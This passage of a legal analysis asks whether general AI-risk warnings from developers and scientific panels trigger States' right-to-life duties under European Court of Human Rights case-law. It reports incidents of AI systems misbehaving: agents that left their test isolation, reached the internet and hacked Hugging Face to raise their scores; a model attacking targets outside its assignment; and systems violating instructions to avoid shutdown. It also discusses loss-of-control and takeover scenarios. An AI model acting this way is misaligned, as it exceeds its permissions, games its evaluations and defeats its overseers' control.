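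According to the Court's *Information Note on the Court's case-law* (2015), the judges observed that the authorities had known of the earthquake risk in the area. The duty of prevention was mainly to reduce the effects of an earthquake through land planning and building control, and it seemed established that the local authorities had failed in their duty to inspect construction. The Court made no finding of a breach on this point because the families had brought that part of the complaint more than six months after the final decision in Turkey. The only violation it found concerned the slow and incomplete prosecutions afterwards, so the passage on prevention shows how the judges understood the duty but was not the basis for the ruling against Turkey.

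A danger can be enough for the regulatory duty even if nobody knows when it will happen, because the date does not change what the State should do. An inspector checks a building's concrete in the same way whether an earthquake will come next month or in forty years. Police, by contrast, can guard a school only for a limited period.

An undated risk also grows with the period considered. Suppose, for illustration, that a town has a one per cent chance of a severe earthquake in any year. An official deciding where to send rescue teams this week could reasonably ignore that risk. But an official approving a block of flats is making a decision that may last fifty years, and the chance of at least one severe earthquake in that time is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. The regulatory duty applies to decisions with long consequences, so it covers risks too remote to justify an emergency measure.

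The climate judgment takes this reasoning furthest. An association of older Swiss women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about global warming, which exposes them to deadly heatwaves. The Court relied heavily on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. These reports were unusually strong evidence of what a government knew, because the panel reviews the whole literature, governments themselves approve the summaries, and Switzerland did not dispute the findings. The Court concluded that States are aware of climate change and able to act against it.

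The Court found, by sixteen votes to one, that Switzerland had breached Article 8. Switzerland had not set a national limit on its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had missed earlier targets of its own. The Court did not decide whether Switzerland had also violated Article 2. It gave States little latitude over whether to pursue emissions cuts, but wide latitude over how to make them. It allowed only the association's complaint to proceed, because the individual women had not shown that climate change affected them personally with enough intensity. Scientific consensus could therefore help prove that Switzerland knew of the danger, but not which people it had to protect.

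### When the science is incomplete

In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), a case about North Sea divers, the Court dealt with a version of the argument that a State may wait for better evidence when experts disagree. Verdonck (2014), in *Case Law, Strasbourg, Vilnes v Norway*, explains that the judgment extended the right to information about health risks under Article 8. A State may have to provide essential information on its own initiative, even when scientists are unsure about the precise nature and extent of the risks.

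In the Italian case the State's duty went well beyond informing the public. For decades criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste in a part of Campania around Naples where about 2.9 million people live. Parliamentary commissions had reported on the problem since the 1990s, and health researchers had found higher rates of some cancers. The applicants could not easily prove that the waste had caused a particular illness, since cancer has many causes and people are exposed to pollution for years.

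The Court did not require that proof. It found a risk to life that was serious, genuine and ascertainable, and held unanimously that Italy had violated Article 2. The authorities had long known of the general danger, so doubt about its exact effect on a given person could not remove their duty to protect people from it. The Court called this a precautionary approach.

This reasoning concerns uncertainty about whether the pollution caused each person's disease. Nobody doubted that there was toxic waste in the ground, where much of it was, or that such substances can kill. The judgment does not extend in the same way to a case where scientists disagree about whether the dangerous thing exists.

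### What a bare prediction lacks

The warnings in these cases differed in several ways from a bare prediction, meaning a statement that some disaster may happen, without evidence or detail that officials could use. Each difference affected what the judges could expect of the State.

The most obvious is that the danger had a location. Officials could have inspected the tip at Ümraniye, the dam above Tyrnauz or the workshops in Malta. A State that doubts a warning of this kind can inspect the site and find out whether the warning is right, which matters for fairness to the authorities. The climate case is the exception, since emissions anywhere affect people everywhere, and there the Court required only laws and targets.

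In most of the cases the State also controlled the source of the danger or the defences against it. Turkish authorities had set up the tip and authorised its operation, which the Court mentioned as a reason for the duty to act. Malta owned the shipyard. Russia controlled the dam and the body that had offered to watch the valley, though not the mud itself. Italy had less control, because private criminals dumped much of the waste, often on private land, but it could map the sites, clean them up and prosecute the dumpers. Control makes it easier to say what the State should have done and weakens the defence that officials could only wait.

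The residents below the tip, the townspeople in the path of the mud, and the repair workers could all be identified as people at risk by where they lived or worked. Like the families near Beslan, they did not have to be named in a warning. But a community beside a rubbish tip is easier to define than a holiday crowd, because the same people are there every day. In the case of the Swiss women, the danger threatened almost everyone, and the judges had trouble deciding who could bring a complaint.

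Finally, the findings behind the warnings were accepted, or at least nobody with relevant expertise had refuted them. Turkish regulations were already based on the fact that methane explodes. The Mountain Institute was the State's own monitoring agency, so Russia could hardly call it unqualified. The asbestos research had gone unrefuted for years, and governments had themselves endorsed the findings on climate. No State in these cases showed that its own experts had examined the warning at the time and reached a different conclusion for good reasons. The Court therefore did not have to say how it would treat an honest scientific disagreement, and this is the largest gap in the case-law.

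Strength in one of these features can partly make up for weakness in another. In Tyrnauz, nobody controlled the natural hazard, but its place and season were known exactly and the missing precaution was cheap. In the Maltese workers' case, no warning was addressed to anyone, but the State was the employer and the science was old. The climate case involved neither a specific place nor a defined group, and the finding that the State knew of the danger rested only on the weight of the scientific evidence and the governments' endorsement of it.

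### Did the Court require operational measures?

Only one of the six judgments expressly imposes an operational duty. In *Öneryıldız* the Court held that Turkey had to take "preventive operational measures" necessary and sufficient to protect the people living near the tip, and it cited *Osman* in the same part of its reasoning. It also faulted the regulatory framework, because no coherent system of supervision had made the authorities work together. The operational finding depended on a known site, mechanism and remedy, not on any attacker or date.

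Budayeva is harder to classify. In its conclusion the Court wrote of a failure to establish a legislative and administrative framework, which is the language of the regulatory duty. But the omissions it described were practical ones in one valley in one summer: no observation posts, no advance warning, and no effective order to keep people out of their flats on 19 July. By that morning the danger was more than a seasonal forecast, because mud had already entered the town. A barrier across one street might have saved the people who went back to bed. These measures are operational, and Russia would have needed no new law to take them.

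In the other cases the missing measures were mainly regulatory. Malta should have legislated or taken other practical steps, such as supplying proper masks and telling workers what they were breathing. Turkey should have enforced its building standards in Çınarcık. Switzerland had to adopt a quantified framework for its emissions, but the Court did not require it to protect individual women from a particular heatwave.

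The two cases with operational measures seem to differ from the rest because experts had already identified the specific precaution. At Ümraniye, the experts' report had noted the lack of a gas-collection system. At Tyrnauz, the institute had specified where the posts should go, which months they should operate and what they would cost. The judges did not have to devise a remedy or choose between alternatives, because the State's own advisers had done so before anyone died. Both precautions also had an advantage over guards and checkpoints, which attackers can change their plans to avoid.

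The Italian case falls between the two groups. The Court gave Italy two years to draw up a comprehensive strategy for the polluted area, set up an independent body to monitor it, and create a public information platform. Like operational measures, these orders address a known danger in a particular place, but they let Italy plan the work over years and decide which sites to clean first.

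## What AI developers and scientific bodies have warned of

Warnings about AI come largely from the people who build it, whereas few of the experts in those cases, who warned about a rubbish tip, a dam or a mineral, had helped create the danger. Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2023 their employees and chief executives have warned of harms ranging from large cyberattacks to human extinction. Scientific panels and government testers have also made their own assessments.

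### Letters and essays

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement. Its signatories, who included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They addressed nobody in particular, gave no evidence, and did not say where or when the danger might arise. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that they did not call for restrictions either. Two months earlier, leading researchers had supported a letter asking for a pause in development, but Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to do so.

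*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, including Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, and Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They offered no data, though many of them work with unreleased models every day.

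The signatories made one request, which was for the United States government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They explained that no company or country would slow down alone, because each is under intense competitive pressure. The Decoder observed in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* that they were asking for the means to slow development, not for an actual slowdown. In personal comments, Ilya Sutskever, the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, warned that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse, while Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI can create ever better AI to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

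Most later warnings mention an incident from the same month. OpenAI had assigned about 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents exchanged messages on a makeshift board, reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to score higher on the test, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

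*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident, which hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. Amodei thought, however, that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

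This is the most closely dated of the public warnings, since it points to some time between March and September 2027, but the area at risk is everywhere with an internet connection. It is one man's extrapolation from a single incident, and he presented it as a worry rather than a forecast.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same continuing access that employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate worldwide. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

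By November, Dario Amodei was calling for laws in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and the overall pace of development. He still considered a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, objects that even Anthropic's idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate".

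### The argument about an intelligence explosion

The most detailed of the public warnings is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twenty-two researchers, including Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. AI systems would do more and more of the research and development (R&D) on their successors, and each generation would act as a larger and faster research workforce that would produce a still better one.

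They rely partly on what companies report about themselves. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code in January 2025 and over 80 per cent in May 2026. AI completed 1 per cent of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26 per cent in August. They also tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

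Faster research need not lead to an explosion, because new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this balance with the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. If r is below 1, each round adds less than the one before and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if r is above 1, it speeds up. With an r of 1.5, for example, doubling the effort would make software about 2.8 times as efficient (2 to the power of 1.5), which is more than enough to double the effort again.

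Historical data from three areas of AI research gave central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's rate would take about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that both conditions are doubtful. The estimates of r are very uncertain. The limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments do. Training a large model can take three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate.

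The paper describes three dangers. AI could make biological and cyber attacks possible before society has prepared for them, people could lose control of AI systems that they no longer oversee, and whoever led the AI race could escape the usual checks on power. The worst case it mentions is human extinction. It recommends that policymakers in general require companies to report on AI's role in research, develop ways to slow or constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare emergency plans.

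Later evidence supports one part of the argument. In November METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate as roughly twice the rate of progress between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase, with less confidence, to AI doing the research. The estimate comes from an outside body and does not depend only on a company's own figures, but its range is wide, and a doubled rate is still far from a tenfold one.

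### Assessments written for governments

The British government published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research that Bengio led with a large group of academics. The series began after Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The reports describe the evidence and leave the choice of policy to governments. Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 edition for the danger of losing control of AI, with consequences that might include extinction, and for its finding that nobody has yet found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems.

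The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 scientists from 37 countries and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026. According to The National, in *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), the report went to all 193 member States before a meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Few other AI warnings have a list of recipients. Ressa said the panel had worked cautiously and included only findings with broad scientific consensus.

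The UN panel's central finding was that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and no reliable method of keeping control over highly autonomous ones. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, as The Citizen reported in *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. The panel also estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, although shortages of energy and good data may slow growth, according to The Straits Times in *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

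The absence of a guarantee is weaker evidence than a finding of danger, because science can rarely guarantee that a new technology is harmless. The laboratory results and the harms that have already happened add to the evidence. The panel linked chatbots that reinforce users' beliefs, whether true or false, to severe mental health incidents, including deaths. It did not say when or where a future catastrophe would happen.

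Governments face what the panel called an "evidence dilemma", since proof may arrive too late to be useful. The panel urged them to cooperate more and to invest in technical expertise, because most countries cannot examine the most advanced models themselves. The Indian Express reports in *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* that a fuller report is due in 2027. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments not to wait for it. dpa-AFX quotes him in *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* as saying, "We can no longer say we did not know." Ressa made the same point to reporters.

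### Findings about particular models

Developers also publish findings about their own products. Several have safety policies that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, known as a capability threshold. OpenAI's policy is called the Preparedness Framework, and its highest level is "Critical". In the April 2025 version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

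On 1 September 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model to reach that level, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber abilities. Two days later OpenAI began to release a version with safeguards to selected customers. The company had chosen the threshold and judged its own model against it, but it had little reason to exaggerate a finding that restricted a product it wanted to sell.

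The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, examined an early version of Astra on a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. This supports OpenAI's judgement that the model is dangerous without safeguards. It is weaker evidence about the version on sale, and a simulation cannot show how often the model would do this on real systems.

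In June 2026, Anthropic published *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a public document about the models' abilities and risks. The company wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

These findings concern a specific product and a danger that already exists. But they do not identify an attacker, victim or target. They also contain no requests to governments, because the developer announces the safeguards itself.

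### The Security Council briefing

The UN Security Council discussed the risks of AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. According to the United Nations' *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It'*, speakers in the 2025 debate called the technology a "double-edged sword" and said its misuse could threaten humanity's existence. On 23 September 2026 the heads of leading companies briefed the Council in person.

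Amodei told the members that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and warned of the misuse of models to develop biological weapons and the loss of control over advanced systems. He asked for narrow agreements that every State could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and for common testing standards. He also wanted an international mechanism for reporting serious incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Altman warned that AI systems could move faster than institutions and make decisions that people no longer understood or controlled. He argued that elected governments, not "labs in San Francisco alone", should take the most important decisions.

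Bengio went further than either. *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, in The Times of Israel, quotes him as saying, "The dangers are real and imminent." His wording is close to the "real and immediate risk" of the Osman test, but he was addressing diplomats and did not describe a particular attack.

The members of the Council heard the warning from the speakers themselves, so there is no doubt about who received it. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and his French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework.

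### What the law obliges developers to report

The developers published most of these warnings by choice. Three laws require them to give information to a public authority.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on the makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when a model's training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These makers must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

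The code of practice of July 2025, which companies may sign to show that they comply, adds reporting deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The report gives the dates, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company has done or proposes to do, and the root cause if the company knows it. Signatories also send the AI Office a report on a model's systemic risks and safeguards when they release it, so the Office receives some information before any harm occurs.

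It is less clear what counts as an incident, and no court has settled the question. The Act's definition concerns AI systems, meaning finished products, while the reporting duty falls on the makers of the underlying models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that relying only on the wording of that definition would defeat the purpose of the duty, and finds support for a broader reading in the code.

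California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within fifteen days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The report must include the date of the incident, a short plain description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

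New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services would oversee them. A European government would not automatically receive a notice sent to an office in California or New York.

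Chan and colleagues cite all three laws and find that the existing rules either do not adequately cover a company's use of AI in its own research or do not specify which indicators to report. The early signs of an intelligence explosion would appear inside a few companies, in systems they had not yet released. Chan and colleagues want standard reports, checked by independent auditors, on indicators such as the share of research that AI produces and the pace of progress.

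Some developers have asked for stronger rules. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called the recent incidents "a warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

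### Evidence on the other side

Forecasts of AI catastrophe vary widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) describes a tournament in which AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their median estimate for outcomes as bad as extinction was 5 per cent, but more than a third gave at least 10 per cent. Both studies predate the capable agents of 2026, and nobody can check a probability of extinction against past cases.

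Experts also disagree about timing. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Among those who expected it before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute has also said its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, according to the title of a November 2026 update cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

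Some scientists reject this picture altogether. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden leap in AI's power and expect it to spread like electricity or computers. They say that they are stating a worldview and do not answer every counter-argument. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, regards today's language models as "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Even if he is right, the findings about Astra would stand, because a model can be dangerous in cybersecurity without having human-level intelligence. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded the same split over loss of control. Some experts thought it implausible, others thought it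 likely, and a third group thought it moderately unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, was also sceptical. He told the Security Council that the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI and that "fear-based narratives" were a poor guide to decisions. His company had used AI to defend itself, as dpa-AFX reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Delangue has an interest in the matter, because Hugging Face distributes open models that anyone can download.

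The companies that give these warnings also have commercial interests. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, published his September essay, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Describing a product as extraordinarily powerful can attract investors, and strict rules can burden smaller competitors more than large ones. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. This makes the call to slow down less credible, but it also fits Amodei's claim that progress is speeding up and that competition prevents any one company from stopping.

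Two powerful governments rejected the call to slow down. President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme" to control AI and would encourage the technology rather than rein it in. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator in the Security Council. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, treated Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China.

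Neither the United States nor China denied that AI could be dangerous. Trump said the United States would be careful and watch AI closely, and his administration agreed on an AI incident hotline with China. China's ambassador to the UN asked for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms. Both governments objected to foreign control and to losing the AI race, which are reasons to refuse a particular remedy, but neither gave a scientific reason to think the warnings were false.

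### The warnings side by side

| Warning | Addressee | Evidence | Harm | Place and time | Action asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on extinction risk, researchers and company heads, May 2023 | The public | None given | Human extinction | None | Make the risk a global priority |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and other academics | Governments | Review of research | Attacks using AI, loss of control | None | None |
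| Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic, June 2026 | The public | Anthropic's assessment of the model | Help for well-resourced attackers | No place; already possible without safeguards | None |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | All 193 UN member States | Research with broad consensus, laboratory tests | Loss of control, malicious use | Worldwide; no date | Cooperate, invest in expertise |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees, July 2026 | US government | Signatories' own position | Development beyond human control | None | Support tools for slowing automated AI development |
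| Critical finding on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, September 2026 | The public and customers | OpenAI's assessment under its own framework | Severe cyberattacks | No place; already possible without safeguards | None |
| September essay, Amodei, 2026 | Companies and governments | Hugging Face incident, faster progress | Botnet across the internet | Worldwide; 6 to 12 months | Embedded evaluators, coordinated limits |
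| Paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Policymakers | Company data, economic models | Attacks, loss of control, unchecked power | Worldwide; possibly within a few years | Reporting rules, ways to constrain AI research, emergency plans |
| Security Council briefing, Amodei, Altman and Bengio, September 2026 | Council members | Speakers' expertise | Biological weapons, loss of control | Worldwide; "imminent", according to Bengio | Narrow agreements, testing standards, incident reporting |
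| Tests of GPT-6 Astra, UK AI Security Institute, September 2026 | The public | Simulated attacks | Attacks that nobody requested | Simulated network only | None |

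## Whether general AI warnings put a State on notice

Suppose that an AI system contributes to a disaster that kills many people in a State bound by the Convention, and that their families sue the State for failing to prevent it. They would have no telex about fighters gathering in a forest. Their evidence would be the letters, reports and speeches in which developers and scientists have warned of such harm since 2023, and they would have to show that these gave the government foreknowledge. The argument needs five premises:

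1. The authorities received the warnings.
2. The sources were credible.
3. The risk to life was real.
4. The risk was immediate.
5. Reasonable measures were within the State's power.

Families who proved all five could draw either of two conclusions. The stronger is that the warnings triggered the operational duty, so officials should have taken concrete measures against a particular threat, as Russia should have done before Beslan. The weaker is that the warnings obliged the State to regulate AI, or at least to find out more about it. The weaker conclusion may hold even if the information was too vague to support the stronger one.

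No court appears to have decided either claim about AI, and there is no sign that anyone has brought one. The closest scholarly work is *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), which argues that the right to life already obliges States to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction, but does not claim that the right requires operational measures. Sancin introduces a collection from a Slovenian research project on AI and States' duties under the right to life. The collection covers the development and use of AI in general.

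### Receiving the warnings

It is easy to prove that States received general warnings about AI. Every UN member State received the UN panel's report, and the members of the Security Council heard the company heads in person. *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (Katanich, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an existential risk. A government that missed all this could have read the documents online. The Maltese asbestos case shows that a State can be treated as knowing published science when one of its officials has the job of following it.

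However, States receive many warnings, on subjects such as pandemics, ageing bridges and solar storms. The president of North Ossetia said that too many poor reports had made it hard to react before Beslan. If receiving a warning were enough to put a State on notice, it would be on notice of every danger that any expert had warned it about.

Officials receive many warnings and need time and staff to sort them, but that does not show that they were unaware of the warnings about AI. The heads of rival companies have appeared before the Security Council to discuss AI, which happens with few subjects, so a government could hardly claim to have missed the message. But receipt proves only that officials knew what the documents contained, which in most cases was a statement that certain experts feared a certain kind of harm.

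### Credible sources

Credibility was not much of an issue in the Beslan case because the warnings came from Russia's own ministries. Most warnings about AI come from companies, whose employees work with models that outsiders cannot see and so may learn of a danger first. OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra also went against its commercial interest. The UN panel and the UK AI Security Institute, which have no products to sell, share some of the concern.

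The objection is that developers also have commercial reasons to call their products dangerous and to ask for strict rules. Not all the academics are detached either, since Druzin signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk.

A motive to exaggerate does not make a warning false, and the Court has relied on warnings from interested parties. The council that obtained the report on methane at Ümraniye wanted to use it against other councils, and the institute that warned about the dam above Tyrnauz was asking for money. Neither State had findings of its own that contradicted the warning. A government that distrusts a developer's warning can ask an independent body to check it.

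The caveats in the AI warnings are a bigger problem. The North Ossetian telex of 18 August 2004 was also hedged, but its senders were unsure about the details of a plan they believed existed, whereas Chan and colleagues are unsure whether an intelligence explosion can happen at all. A court would therefore have to judge the credibility of each claim separately. OpenAI's assessment of a model it has tested, for example, deserves more weight than its employees' opinions about the future of humanity.

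### A real risk

According to ECHR Blog's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025), the Court in the Italian waste case found it enough that the authorities had information raising "credible prima facie concerns" about life-threatening effects on health. It did not require proof that pollution had killed anyone in particular. The families could argue that authorities have similar information about AI. OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a test and attacked a real company, and government testers have seen a model attack targets outside its assignment. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) notes that the case for limits on AI used to rest on extrapolation and now rests partly on incident reports.

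But these incidents killed nobody, and predicting mass death from them requires further extrapolation. Forecasters disagree widely about how likely mass death is. Druzin and colleagues accept that there is no scientific consensus and that most of the experts who warn of extinction do not claim it is likely.

A low probability of extinction does not settle whether a State is on notice, because so many lives are at stake. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would mean a chance of about 1 in 20,000 each year, and the AI specialists' 3 per cent about 1 in 2,500. In a country of ten million people, that is an average of roughly 500 deaths a year on the first estimate and 4,000 on the second. Governments regulate roads and factories to prevent fewer deaths than that. The average is partly misleading, because in nearly every year nobody would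 die from this cause. The estimates also cannot be checked against any past record. The Court has never multiplied probability by casualties in this way, although it mentioned the magnitude of the threat at Beslan.

The Italian judgment does not help establish a real risk of extinction, because experts disagree about whether an AI capable of causing it will ever exist. A real risk of serious cyberattacks is easier to establish, because OpenAI and government testers have examined a model that can carry them out.

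Hindsight would make the warnings look clearer than they were. After a disaster, the families would quote the predictions that had come true and leave out the rest. The documents are dated, so a court could establish what officials could have read at the time, but to be fair it would have to read the sceptics as well. In 2025 a minister could have read both the *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology.

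### An immediate risk

The Court no longer requires a near date for the harm in environmental cases. According to the commentary *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland*, the climate judgment defined a "real and imminent" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to life, with an element of "material and temporal proximity" to the harm. Strasbourg Observers, a blog about the Court's case-law, notes that the Court applied the same definition to the Italian pollution. The families could argue that Astra's cyber abilities already exist, and that the six to twelve months given in Amodei's September essay is shorter than the two years between the methane report and the explosion at Ümraniye.

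But proximity also depends on who is in danger. The people at risk in the Italian and Turkish cases lived on or near the waste. The general AI warnings identify no attacker, target or date, and the botnet Amodei warns of could harm anyone who depends on the internet. In Tagayeva the Court accepted a "potential target population" of families at school celebrations in a few districts on one morning, whereas here the population would be everyone. Bengio calls the dangers "imminent", but that does not supply the missing details.

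One reply is that the operational duty sometimes extends to "general protection to society", even without identifiable victims. In *Mastromatteo*, however, the Italian State had custody of the prisoners who went on to kill. The same reasoning could apply to a government that ran dangerous AI agents itself, or that let one of these models escape from its own laboratory. It gives little support to a claim against a government whose only connection with the danger is that its residents are online.

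A general warning therefore does not trigger the operational duty at this point. Years of Chechen hostage-taking did not put Russia under that duty in the Moscow theatre case, and general knowledge that AI may someday help an attacker is an even weaker basis for it.

### Measures within the State's power

People who warn about AI have also proposed remedies, including independent evaluators, reporting rules and emergency plans, and the EU has already enacted some of them. This helps the families, since judges find it easier to fault a State when experts had named the missing precaution. But most of these proposals are laws or institutions, which would not set out what a police chief or a hospital manager should do on a particular day, as an operational measure must.

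The next difficulty is that regulating AI could mean losing some of its benefits. Druzin and colleagues discuss the legal scholar John McGinnis, who thinks rules against existential risk would sacrifice substantial and certain benefits to prevent a speculative harm. He would wait until regulators know more. They also quote Castro and McLaughlin, who fear that precautionary rules would slow economic growth and social progress.

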